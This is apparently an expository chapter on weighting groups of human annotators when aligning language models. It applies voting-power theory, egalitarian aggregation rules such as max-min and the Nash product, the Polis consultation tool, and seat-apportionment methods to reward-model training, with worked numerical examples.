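Developers can also apply the weights earlier, by fitting one reward model to everyone's choices and counting some people's choices more than others'. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, worked out how such weights affect a model's behaviour. They assumed that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and measured how much more utility a person gets when the trained model chooses between two responses than when a coin flip decides.

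A cluster's weight comes closest to equalling its influence when the training questions match those the model gets in use. Standard RLHF then gives everyone the same expected utility as a lottery that, for each question, draws an annotator with probability set by the training weights and follows that person's choice. If a cluster has 14% of the weight, the lottery picks one of its annotators 14% of the time.

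A cluster's influence matches its weight when the model picks responses with exactly the probabilities the reward model predicts, but training often pushes the model further towards the favoured response. Suppose 56% of the labels favour one of two responses, and the original model wrote both equally often. If the training strength β is 1, the trained model writes the favoured response 56% of the time, but if β is 10, it does so 92% of the time and the other 44% of labels have little effect.

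Intensity still matters in the lottery, but its effect is capped, unlike in a weighted sum of rewards. If C's members choose with Bradley-Terry noise, they pick z over x 62% of the time. Multiplying their rewards by 5 raises this to 92%, and larger multipliers only bring it closer to 100%.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also derive how total welfare changes when one person's answer to one question gets slightly more weight. The change is the gap between that person's probability of choosing a response and the model's, multiplied by how sensitive welfare is to a change in the model on that question. Extra weight for C's members therefore has no effect where their choice probabilities already match the model's.

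This makes it hard to reach a chosen compromise by giving each cluster a single weight. To make the model follow a particular weighted average of preferences, developers may have to vary each annotator's weight from question to question, which requires annotator IDs. With anonymous labels that all count equally, training can match at most one set of preferences exactly, whatever mix of questions the developers use.

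The analysis used preferences fitted to 2,387 annotators in Community Alignment, with each response described by 15 features. Some annotators did worse than they would have with coin flips, both under standard RLHF and under the policy with the highest average utility. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum utility is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. That extra weight depends on what everyone else wants, so it can't be determined from a group's size alone. These results are calculated from a simplified model of preferences, and how well they carry over to a trained language model depends on how much the 15 features leave out.

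### When weights become votes

Strong training brings a model close to a weighted majority vote on each pair of responses. Normalising rewards can do the same. If every cluster's rewards run from 0 to 1 and a prompt has only two responses, each cluster gives 1 to its favourite and 0 to the other, so the weighted sum is a weighted vote.

Political scientists measure influence in such votes with the Banzhaf index. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, define it as the probability that a vote is decisive when everyone votes independently and is equally likely to choose either side. With three clusters, the other two can vote in four ways, so a cluster's index is the fraction of those cases in which its vote decides the outcome.

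| Weights of A, B and C | Weight needed to win | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56, 30, 14 | more than half | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 49, 30, 21 | more than half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 49, 38, 13 | more than half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 56, 30, 14 | at least two thirds | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With weights of 56, 30 and 14, A wins every vote, and the other two clusters have no influence. With 49, 30 and 21, any two clusters can outvote the third, so all three have the same power. C has less weight in the third row than in the first, but its power rises from 0 to 1/2 because A no longer has a majority. In the last row, a new response must win two thirds of the weight to replace a default. A can then block any change but needs the support of either B or C to make one.

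Such reversals occur in real institutions. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) reports that a proposed reform of the International Monetary Fund would have cut the voting weight of 38 countries but raised their Banzhaf power. There are other power indices, such as the Shapley-Shubik index, and *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) cautions that none is right for every purpose. But under majority rule, they all assign all the power to a cluster with more than half the weight.

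### How the partition can reverse the result

So far each cluster has been unanimous. When clusters are divided, the result can also depend on which annotators share a cluster. Suppose four annotators prefer the first of two responses and five prefer the second. A developer sorts the nine into three clusters of three, and each cluster votes with its majority. If the four are split 2, 2 and 0 across the clusters, they win two clusters and the first response wins. If they are split 3, 1 and 0, or 2, 1 and 1, they win only one cluster and the second response wins.

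All three clusters have the same weight throughout, and the annotators' preferences don't change. Someone could create the 2, 2, 0 split on purpose, but random sorting would also produce it 21% of the time. With more and larger clusters, an even smaller minority can win. In nine clusters of nine, 25 of the 81 annotators are enough if they hold five places in each of five clusters. In the limit, just over a quarter of the annotators can decide the outcome.

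The reversal happens because a cluster's verdict leaves out its margin, so a cluster that splits 2 to 1 counts as much as a unanimous one. If the members' votes for each response were added up across clusters, the totals would be 4 and 5, and the majority would win.

### Penrose's square-root law

Clustering followed by a vote among clusters is a two-tier voting system, like a council in which each country casts one block of votes. *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (2025) puts in the same category the US Electoral College and ensemble learning, which combines the outputs of several models. An annotator changes the final result only if their vote changes their cluster's verdict and that verdict changes the result. If votes are independent, the annotator's power is the product of the probabilities of these two events.

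In 1946, with the new United Nations in mind, Lionel Penrose calculated the probability that one member changes a group's verdict. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018) give a short derivation in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*. In a cluster of n = 2k + 1 members, each independently and equally likely to prefer either response, one member is decisive only if the other 2k split k to k. The probability is the number of ways to choose k people out of 2k, divided by 2^(2k), which is approximately √(2/(πn)) for large n.

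Each member of a cluster four times as large therefore has half the chance of deciding its verdict. In the example, the chance is about 11% for each member of A, 15% for B and 21% for C. To give all annotators equal power over the final result, a cluster's power has to grow with the square root of its size. Power proportional to size would give members of large clusters too much, because a member's chance of deciding the verdict falls more slowly than the cluster's size grows.

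The square roots of 56, 30 and 14 give shares of 45%, 33% and 22%. These shares are targets for power, but using them as weights does not achieve them, because any two of the three clusters would form a majority and all three would have equal power. Unless there are ties, majority voting among three clusters either gives them equal power or puts a single cluster in control. Kurz and colleagues note that weights and power converge only as the number of groups grows.

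### Weighting by what is at stake

Equal power does not guarantee the greatest total benefit. The lottery that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyze can lose almost all the attainable benefit when a small group cares strongly about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite. No fixed weights prevent this, because the lottery depends only on which side people are on, not how strongly they care.

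Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, found the weights that maximise total expected utility when each country sends one representative to vote on a yes-or-no question. A country's best weight is the expected net benefit to its citizens when their representative's side wins. If everyone cares equally and 62% of citizens favour the winning side, the net benefit is 24% of the population (62% minus 38%). A country's weight rises when its citizens feel more strongly or agree more with each other.

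Their smallest example has two countries with one citizen each and a third with three. Each citizen independently favours either side with equal probability. When a one-person country gets its way, its net benefit is 1. When the large country gets its way, its net benefit is 3 if its citizens all agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1 if they split 2 to 1. That averages 1.5, so the best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, which amount to one vote per country. Total expected utility is then 1.75, compared with 1.5 under weights proportional to population, which let the large country decide everything. If its three citizens always agreed, its weight would be 3, and letting it decide everything would be best.

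Maximising total expected gain does not guarantee anyone a fair share. When the third country has five citizens, its best weight is 1.875, and either small country can still change the outcome. When it has seven, its best weight is about 2.19, and the small countries can never change the outcome. The expected gain for each of their citizens falls from 0.25 to zero.

To derive weights from population alone, Barberà and Jackson count everyone's stake as equal, partly because comparing utilities is difficult in practice and in principle. The same difficulty leaves the scale of C's rewards undetermined. They then model each country as blocks of like-minded people, with each block's views independent of the others'. If blocks are the same size everywhere, large countries have more of them and the best weights grow roughly with the square root of population. If every country has the same number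 of blocks, the best weights are proportional to population.

### Why correlated opinions favour proportional weights

The square-root law depends on votes being as independent as coin flips. If they were, the percentage margin would be proportional to the number of voters raised to the power −0.5, so large groups would have much closer results than small ones. Gelman and colleagues tested this on US presidential results by state from 1960 to 2000. The best-fitting exponent was −0.16, so size made little difference. They found the same pattern in state legislatures, Congress and national elections in Europe.

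They attribute this to national, regional and local swings, which move many voters together. To check, they removed the national swing from the data and randomly reassigned congressional districts to states. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what the square-root law requires. When margins do not shrink as the electorate grows, a voter's chance of being decisive is proportional to 1/n, so weights proportional to population give everyone roughly equal power.

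Kirsch and Toth (2021), in *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit*, reach a similar answer by asking which weights make a council's vote match a referendum as closely as possible. When groups are independent, the best weight for each is the average margin of victory within the group, counted in people. In their model, each issue pushes all members of a group in the same direction by a random amount. In a large enough group, this shared push accounts for nearly all of the margin, so the margin grows in proportion to the group's size.

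How large a cluster must be for proportional weights to fit depends on the strength of the shared push. If the push typically moves a member's chance of voting yes from 50% to 55% or 45%, it and pure chance contribute about equally to the margin in a group of 64. In a group of 14, chance contributes more, and square-root weights are more accurate. A dataset with thousands of annotators would have clusters large enough for proportional weights even if their members agreed only slightly more often than chance.

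Preference-based clusters fit the correlated case by design, because a clustering algorithm groups people whose judgments are correlated. Random sorting would produce groups like the reshuffled districts. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018), in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, find the same distinction for decisions on a continuous scale, such as the level of a tax. Square-root weights equalise influence when opinions vary independently, and proportional weights do so when people are polarised along group lines. Barberà and Jackson mention the extreme case in which each country is a single block. Its representative's vote then conveys everything about its citizens' views, and weighting by population loses nothing.

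The fit is looser for clusters based on recorded traits, such as the gender groups whose labelling habits hardly differed. It also varies between prompts. In the earlier example of a large cluster splitting first, A's members all agree on one prompt but split 28 to 28 on another, while B and C each stay united. If the two kinds of prompt were equally common, A's average net benefit from winning would be 28 instead of 56. The best weights would then be 28, 30 and 14, and any two clusters would form a majority, so C, which had no power before, would have as much as A.

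Developers can estimate such weights by averaging each cluster's margins over many prompts. The margins should come from prompts that the algorithm did not use to form the clusters, because it grouped annotators by their agreement on the prompts it did use. For political groups, *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025) uses votes to estimate how strongly members' choices are linked, and derives council weights from that estimate.

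Dependence between clusters is a harder problem. Annotators in all clusters probably prefer a correct answer to a garbled one, and on contested prompts two clusters may be reliably opposed. Kirsch and Toth show that when opinions are also correlated across groups, the best weight is a constant plus an amount proportional to size. The US Electoral College uses this form, giving every state two electors plus a number based on population. The constant favours small groups partly because their votes help predict what everyone else thinks, so it does not protect unusual views.

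Strong influence between voters can leave the best weights undetermined. *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters* (Kirsch and Toth, 2021) models voters who influence one another directly. If the influence is strong and positive everywhere, the groups nearly always agree and any weights work equally well. If the groups form two opposed camps, only the difference between the camps' total weights matters, and each camp's total can be divided among its groups in any way. A small cluster that usually sides with a larger one could therefore receive almost any weight without affecting how well the system tracks the majority.

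Some of these arguments for proportional weights aim to give each person equal influence, while others aim to reproduce a headcount or maximise a total. When A, B and C are each unanimous and everyone's stake counts equally, proportional weights reproduce the headcount and maximise the total by letting A's 56% decide every prompt with two responses. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* summarises work by Beisbart and Bovens, who find that proportional weights are best for total utility when members of each group agree perfectly, but that equalising people's expected utilities requires equal weights for every group, whatever its size.

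## What happens when clusters count equally, or the worst-served counts most?

Equal weights give cluster C's 14 members the same say as cluster A's 56, so each member of C counts four times as much as each member of A. Instead of fixing weights, developers who want to protect small clusters can also judge a policy by how it treats whichever cluster fares worst. These approaches can favour different responses even with the same rewards.

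### Four rules on one example

Equal weighting averages the clusters' rewards regardless of cluster size. The max-min rule chooses the response whose lowest reward for any cluster is highest. A cluster's regret is the difference between the most reward it could have had and what it gets, and minimax regret chooses the response whose largest regret is smallest. The Nash product, from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, multiplies the clusters' rewards instead of adding them. Its population-weighted version first raises each reward to the power of the cluster's share of annotators, so the exponent is 0.56 for A's reward and 0.14 for C's.

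| Rule | x | y | z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population weights, for comparison | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 | x |
| Equal weights | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.50 | y |
| Max-min (lowest reward) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | z |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | y |
| Population-weighted Nash product | 0 | 0.58 | 0.50 | y |

C's favourite wins only under max-min. Under minimax regret, y wins because it leaves A 0.4 and C 0.3 below the reward from their best responses, while x and z each leave some cluster 0.5 below. The Nash product for x is 0, however small C's exponent is, because C's reward for x is 0.

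A policy can also mix responses. Mixing does not help under max-min, because C can never get more than 0.5 and z already provides that. Under minimax regret, writing x 35% of the time, y 37% and z 28% cuts the largest regret from 0.40 to 0.29. The Nash product is highest with a less even mix of about 81% y, 15% x and 3% z.

Max-min and the Nash product also depend on where each cluster's rewards start. Comparisons determine only the gaps between rewards, so adding 1 to all of C's rewards would predict the same annotator choices. But it would change the max-min choice from z to y, because C would no longer be the worst-off cluster, and the Nash choice from y to x. The choices under equal weights and minimax regret would not change, since those rules depend only on gaps. A developer who uses max-min therefore has to decide what a reward of zero means for each cluster before identifying the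 worst-off one. Of the four rules, only the Nash product is unaffected by the scale of a cluster's rewards.

### Splitting and merging clusters

When clusters count equally, the result depends on how many clusters each group is split into. Suppose the algorithm splits A into two clusters of 28 whose members still agree about everything. The averages over four clusters are 0.60 for x, 0.575 for y and 0.50 for z, so x replaces y as the winner. Splitting C instead would make z the winner, with 0.50 against 0.475 for y. Such splits can happen by accident, as when A divided over a single extra prompt.

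Splitting a cluster this way does not change the result under max-min or minimax regret, because a second copy of a cluster changes neither the lowest reward nor the largest regret. It does not change the population-weighted Nash product either, because two copies with exponents of 0.28 each together contribute as much as one cluster with an exponent of 0.56.

Merging is the greater danger for max-min. If the developer asks for two clusters and the algorithm merges B and C, their combined average rewards are 0.27 for x, 0.68 for y and 0.50 for z. Max-min then chooses y, and C gets 0.2 instead of 0.5. The rule protects only the clusters that the algorithm finds, and it protects each cluster's average rather than its worst-off member.

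### Training for the worst-served cluster

Chakraborty and colleagues applied the max-min rule to RLHF in 2024, starting with a theorem about pooled reward models. They define a group's alignment gap as the reward it would get from a policy trained for it alone minus the reward it gets from the pooled policy, after the usual penalty for drift. They proved a lower bound on this gap for the group whose preferences differ most from the rest. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinct, as training gets stronger, and as the group's share of annotators falls.

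The bound depends on a group's size only through one minus the group's share, which is 0.86 for a group of 14% and 0.99 for a group of 1%. Distinctive preferences therefore affect the bound more than small group size does. The researchers call the theorem an impossibility result, but it doesn't favor max-min in particular, because when groups want different things, any single policy gives at least one of them less than its own policy would. In the example, max-min gives A 0.5 less than A's own policy would.

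Their training procedure repeatedly estimates each cluster's average reward under the current policy, then updates the policy to raise the lowest average. If another cluster's average becomes the lowest, the next updates target that one. Over many rounds, this resembles using a weighted sum whose weights are determined during training. In the example, a weighted sum could favour z only if C's weight were at least 39%, nearly three times its share of annotators.

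In a small test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of the simulated preferences were for positive film reviews and 20% were for short ones. The pooled model wrote positive but long reviews, and the max-min model wrote short, positive ones. A review can easily be both short and positive, so the max-min model could satisfy the minority with little loss to the majority.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and three pairs of groups with opposing tastes. GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the results. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each trained model beat the original by a group's standards. The pooled models learned from data in which the first group of each pair was either the same size as the second or ten times as large.

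| Group's preference | Max-min | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple enough for a schoolchild | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Clear only to a PhD student | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Concise | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Thorough | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Friendly and funny | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Unfriendly | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

The max-min model learned from two groups of equal size, so the fair comparison is with the pooled model in the 1:1 column. Max-min leads that model by 8, 2 and 3 points for the second group in each pair, and by less than 2 points for the first. Its lead over the 10:1 pooled model is 10 to 15 points for the second groups, but nearly two thirds of that apparent benefit to minorities comes from the balance of the data. The pooled reward model's accuracy for the second group also fell as that group's share of the data shrank, which supports this explanation.

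With 50 test prompts, a win rate can easily be off by 7 points by chance. The max-min model also beat the original model for both groups in every pair, including people who wanted friendly answers and people who wanted unfriendly ones, so some of its success probably comes from better answers overall rather than a fair division between the groups.

### When the worst-served cluster has little data

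Max-min also has a practical problem that doesn't show up with an even split. Training concentrates on the worst-served cluster's reward model, which has few comparisons to learn from if that cluster is small. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review test with minorities of different sizes and found that the max-min model served smaller minorities worse. The minority needed roughly 20% of the data to be served nearly as well as the majority, so a cluster like C would be too small.

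Their analysis bounds the error in each cluster's reward model. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that cluster, so a cluster with a quarter of the data has twice the possible error. When this error is large, a max-min policy may optimize for preferences that the cluster does not have, or even misidentify which cluster is worst off.

The proposed remedy is to fit part of the reward model to everyone's comparisons. A shared layer learns a small number of traits that matter to people in general, and each cluster's data only has to determine how much that cluster values each trait. The policy still maximises the lowest cluster reward.

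Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the first task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were positive and, to a lesser extent, short. In the second, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority wanted brief ones and the minority wanted elaborate, step-by-step explanations. The researchers used automatic scores in place of people and assumed everyone's group was known. The table shows the minority's average score.

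| Minority's share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared layer | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

For comparison, a max-min policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. The shared layer helped at every minority size on reviews, but only up to 10% on mathematics. Above that, the minority did better with its own reward model. A plausible explanation is that the shared traits come mostly from the majority's choices and miss some of what is distinctive about the minority, which matters more once the minority has enough data to train its own model well. The mathematics results are also erratic. With separate models, a 1% minority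 scored higher than a 5% one, even though more data should not lower the score, so small differences in these columns are unreliable.

### Does aiming at the worst-served cluster help it?

Max-min should at least do well on the outcome it optimizes, that of the worst-served group. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) tested this in *APPA* by training three small language models to match groups' answers to opinion surveys. The groups were countries in one dataset and US demographic groups in another. A separate model predicted each group's answers, and the reward measured how close the language model came to those predictions.

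The researchers combined the groups' rewards by averaging them equally, taking the lowest, or using weights that adapt during training. The adaptive method keeps a running average of each group's reward and gives more weight to groups with lower averages. A group whose running average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. No group's weight falls to zero, and the method returns to a plain average once the groups' rewards are nearly equal.

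The table shows the worst-served country's score. In the first task, the models estimated what percentage of a group would choose each answer. In the second, they ranked the answers by popularity.

| Task and model | Equal weights | Lowest reward only | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages, Gemma-2-2B | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| Percentages, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.834 |
| Percentages, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.809 |
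| Rankings, Gemma-2-2B | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Rankings, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Rankings, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |

On percentages, with two of the three models, using only the lowest reward left the worst-served country no better off than equal weights did. On rankings it always helped that country, but it sometimes greatly reduced the average score across all countries, which fell from 0.526 to 0.451 with Llama. Srewa and colleagues point out that the rule ignores every group but one at each step, which can stall learning. Also, the country that fares worst on one question may do well on the others, so raising the lowest reward on each question does not necessarily raise the lowest average.

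Adaptive weights did best in all six rows, but they had no such clear advantage on the US data. In the ranking task, the lowest-reward rule served the worst-off demographic group slightly better with two of the three models. These were multiple-choice surveys with predicted preferences, so the results may not extend to the longer answers people usually want from a chatbot.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a related method to reduce the largest regret of any cluster. They begin with equal cluster weights and train the policy for a while on everyone's comparisons, counting each person's according to their clusters' weights. They then estimate each cluster's regret, multiply its weight by a number that grows exponentially with that regret, and train again.

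They tested the method on simulated annotators from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, whose choices followed national survey results. Its largest regret for any cluster was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for pooled DPO. Giving each cluster's own model an equal share of the responses did worst, at 3.54. In a second test, with simulated personalities, the largest regret fell less, from 4.14 with pooled DPO to 3.44, and another cluster's regret rose from 1.46 to 1.74. All these figures measure regret against each cluster's own trained model, so a badly trained cluster model would distort them.

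In the survey test, Mexico had the largest regret under both the pooled model and the new method, although it supplied 30% of the annotators. Britain supplied 15% and had no regret under the new method. So the worst-served cluster is not always small, and a rule that helps it may not help minorities.

### Choosing whose feedback to collect

Developers can also favour poorly served people before training begins, by choosing whose judgments to pay for. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers datasets in which an AI model predicts most people's choices and developers use a limited budget to buy real labels for the rest. The model predicts some people's choices less accurately than others', so the training data contains more mistakes about those people's views.

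The researchers give each person a utility u, which here measures how accurately the data represent that person's choices. They then choose labels to maximise a weighted sum of u^ρ/ρ over everyone, or of log u when ρ is 0. Setting ρ to 1 maximises average utility, and lower values give more weight to people with low utility. Setting ρ to 0 is the same as maximising a weighted Nash product, and sufficiently negative values lead to the max-min choice whatever weights people have.

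The same formula connects the rules in the three-cluster example. With weights of 56%, 30% and 14%, x wins if ρ is above about 0.7, y wins if ρ is between about −1.1 and 0.7, and z wins if ρ is lower. A developer therefore has many options between proportional weights and max-min.

Ding and colleagues tested the approach on simulated people, using labels for 20% of the comparisons. Three larger AI models helped estimate where the first model's predictions were likely to be wrong. Lowering ρ from 1 to −5 improved the data for the worst-represented tenth of people by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. There was little inequality to correct, since this tenth started at a utility of about 77%, compared with an average of 82%.

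Doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of people had a much larger effect. It raised that group's utility by 9 to 10 points and directed over a third of the budget to it, but lowered utility both on average and for the worst-represented tenth. Also lowering ρ to −5 reversed part of that loss, because the favoured group's priority for further labels fell as its data improved.

These differences nearly disappeared after training. In the two datasets where the researchers compared four settings of the weights and ρ, no measure of the trained models' accuracy varied by more than 0.13 points. Buying labels where the AI was probably wrong, rather than at random, raised accuracy by at least 0.37 points, so in this experiment it helped poorly represented people more than giving them priority did.

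### Polis and agreement across groups

Polis, an online consultation tool, has used a version of the Nash product for years. Taiwan used Polis in consultations on how to regulate Uber. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The software places people with similar votes close together on a two-dimensional map, then uses k-means to divide them into groups. To find statements with support across these groups, it takes the share of each group that agrees and multiplies the shares together, so a group of 30 people counts as much as a group of 3,000. Its developers call the result group-informed consensus.

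In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) call the assumption behind such tools the "bridging hypothesis": a statement represents the public if people who otherwise have little in common endorse it. They regard this as a designers' choice that is open to challenge, and argue that the results should guide debate rather than bind anyone.

If the rewards in the example were approval rates, the products would be 0 for x, 0.108 for y and 0.125 for z. Polis would put z first, whereas the population-weighted Nash product chooses y. But if the software split A into two identical groups, y would lead z by 0.065 to 0.063. (Polis also makes a small correction for groups with few votes, which does not change either order.)

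The number of groups is less certain than Polis reports suggest. The software always looks for between two and five groups, and as votes arrive it starts each new calculation from the previous one. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) recalculated the groups for 112 conversations from the final votes alone. The number of groups changed in 42 conversations, rising in 33 and falling in 9. He does not claim that the new numbers are better. Since the product depends on the number of groups, the same votes could support more than one ranking of the statements.

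Polis also influences which statements people see. Its intended formula for choosing the next statement favours those that have already won agreement. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported gets 121 times the priority of one that everyone opposed, if the two are otherwise alike. If other participants oppose a small group's statement early on, it could then rarely appear, even to people who would support it.

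Anthropic, which Gelauff lists among the organisations that have used Polis, consulted a representative sample of about a thousand US adults to draft a constitution, a set of written principles for training its model Claude. The process gave each opinion group an equal say over statements, but the principles still had to shape the model through training. Agreement across groups at the drafting stage does not guarantee that the finished model treats those groups equally well, or that people feel represented. In a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, which Gelauff cites, participants felt better represented by a summary based on computational social choice than by one from Polis.

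### Does the worst-served cluster get a veto?

Chakraborty and colleagues base max-min on an egalitarian principle from Amartya Sen's work on social choice, that society should maximise the utility of its worst-off individual. The principle is somewhat persuasive when one model serves everybody, because a small cluster that keeps losing under proportional weights gains nothing from other people's satisfaction. Its members may also have more at stake, as students who need Pell Grants do.

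But max-min protects clusters rather than individuals, regardless of their size. It would still choose z if C had one member instead of 14. That person would gain 0.3 compared with y, while each of B's 30 members would lose 0.4. If C's rewards were a tenth as large, at 0, 0.02 and 0.05, the rule would still choose z to give C an extra 0.03. A cluster with low rewards for every possible response would always be the worst off, so its rewards would decide the model's behaviour on every prompt. Its rewards could be that low because of an arbitrary zero point, a few careless annotators, or members' hostility to what the model is for.

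Minimax regret prevents a permanently dissatisfied cluster from deciding the result, because a cluster that dislikes every response equally has no regret. The rule would still choose y if C's rewards were divided by ten. But this rule ignores cluster size too, so one annotator with strong and unusual preferences can have the largest regret and determine the result. It also doesn't distinguish a cluster deprived of useful information from one deprived of insults about its neighbours. Population weights make the Nash product sensitive to cluster size, but a single annotator whose reward for a response is zero can still rule that response out.

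Intermediate values of ρ weaken the veto without removing the protection. With 14 members, C gets its favourite response once ρ falls below about −1.1. If C had only one member and the other clusters stayed the same, ρ would have to fall below about −4.5. At ρ = −2, then, a cluster of 14 could overrule the other 86 annotators to avoid a very poor outcome, but a lone annotator with the same preferences could not.

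## Can clusters be given seats the way parties are?

Cluster weights can be any fractions, so weighting A, B and C by size requires no rounding. Rounding is necessary when a fixed number of equal seats has to represent all the annotators.

If the reward models in an ensemble all count equally, each one is a seat. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proves that a small ensemble can come close to matching how annotators divide over pairs of responses. Simulated juries have seats too. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes one with six men and six women, split evenly between four ethnic groups. Seats also arise when a project pays for a fixed number of labels per item, say five, and must decide which clusters the five annotators come from.

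Dividing seats in proportion to size is called the apportionment problem. American politicians have argued about it since 1792, when Alexander Hamilton and Thomas Jefferson proposed different methods for the House of Representatives.

### Dividing five seats

With 100 annotators and five seats, one seat stands for 20 people. The clusters' exact shares are therefore 2.8 seats for A, 1.5 for B and 0.7 for C. Three methods of turning such shares into whole numbers are common:

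- Largest remainder (Hamilton's method): give each cluster the whole part of its exact share, then give the leftover seats to the clusters with the largest fractions. A, B and C start with 2, 1 and 0. The two leftover seats go to A (0.8) and C (0.7), and the result is 3, 1, 1.
- D'Hondt (Jefferson's method): hand out the seats one at a time. Each time, divide a cluster's size by 1 if it has no seats yet, by 2 if it has one, by 3 if it has two, and so on. The cluster with the highest figure gets the seat.
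- Sainte-Laguë (Webster's method): do the same, but divide by 1, 3, 5 and so on.

| Divisor | A (56) | B (30) | C (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 30 | 14 |
| 2 | 28 | 15 | 7 |
| 3 | 18.7 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 14 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 6 | 2.8 |

D'Hondt uses every row. The five highest figures are 56, 30, 28, 18.7 and 15, so A gets three seats, B gets two and C gets none. Sainte-Laguë skips the even rows. The five highest figures are then 56, 30, 18.7, 14 and 11.2, so A gets three seats and B and C get one each. The choice of divisors therefore decides whether C has a place in the ensemble. In a ten-seat example in *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (2016), Sainte-Laguë gives the two smallest parties one seat each, while D'Hondt gives both of those seats to the largest party.

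D'Hondt and Sainte-Laguë both divide each cluster's size by a set number of annotators per seat and round the result. At 14.5 annotators per seat, clusters A, B and C are worth 3.86, 2.07 and 0.97 seats, which D'Hondt rounds down to 3, 2 and 0. At 21 per seat, they are worth 2.67, 1.43 and 0.67, which Sainte-Laguë rounds to the nearest whole numbers, 3, 1 and 1. Janson's *Asymptotic bias of some election methods* (2011) calculates each method's average bias as the number of seats varies. Under D'Hondt, a party with a fraction p of the votes, among m parties, gets on average (mp − 1)/2 seats more than its exact share. By this formula, A gets 0.34 seats too many, B gets 0.05 too few and C gets 0.29 too few. Very small parties lose about half a seat. Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder have no such bias.

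Small changes in size can also matter. With 16 members instead of 14, C would take the fifth seat from B under D'Hondt. Gölz, Peters and Procaccia (2022), in *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins*, note that New York lost a seat in the House after the 2020 census but would have kept it with 89 more residents. Adding seats helps C too, but it needs only four in total under Sainte-Laguë or largest remainder and seven under D'Hondt. (With six, C ties with A for the last one.)

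How much influence a seat gives C depends on how the developer uses the ensemble. A holds three of the five seats under all three methods, so if the members vote between two responses, A always wins and C's seat has no effect. If the developer averages the members' rewards, x wins in every case. But if the model follows one randomly drawn member for each response, C's reward model guides a fifth of the responses under Sainte-Laguë and none under D'Hondt.

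### What a method should guarantee

The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Peyton Young developed much of the modern theory. In *Stability, Coalitions, and Schisms in Proportional Representation Systems* (1977), they argued that politicians should debate the properties they want a method to have, and let those properties determine the numbers. This is good advice for developers, who could otherwise look at the clusters before picking whichever method gives the result they prefer.

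One such property, lower quota, requires that every cluster get at least its exact share rounded down. Upper quota caps each cluster at its exact share rounded up, and *Beyond Lower Quota* (2026) uses it to guard against overrepresentation. Neither property guarantees C a seat, because its exact share is 0.7 seats, which rounds down to 0 and up to 1.

D'Hondt always satisfies lower quota but can badly violate upper quota. If the 44 annotators outside A fell into four clusters of 11, A's fifth figure, 11.2, would still exceed 11, so A would take all five seats with 56% of the annotators.

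House monotonicity requires that adding a seat never take a seat away from any party. For an ensemble, this means that training one more reward model should not take a model away from any cluster. The largest remainder method fails this test. Suppose three clusters have 43, 43 and 14 members. With three seats, their exact shares are 1.29, 1.29 and 0.42, and each cluster gets one seat. With four seats, the shares are 1.72, 1.72 and 0.56. The two large clusters now have the largest fractions, so they get two seats each and the small cluster loses its only seat.

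A state or party can lose a seat when a legislature grows, which is known as the Alabama paradox. After the 1880 census, officials found that Alabama would get eight seats in a House of 299 but seven in a House of 300. *Criteria for Proportional Representation* (Balinski and Young, 1976) gives an example in which two of six parties each lose a seat when a parliament grows from 37 to 38 seats.

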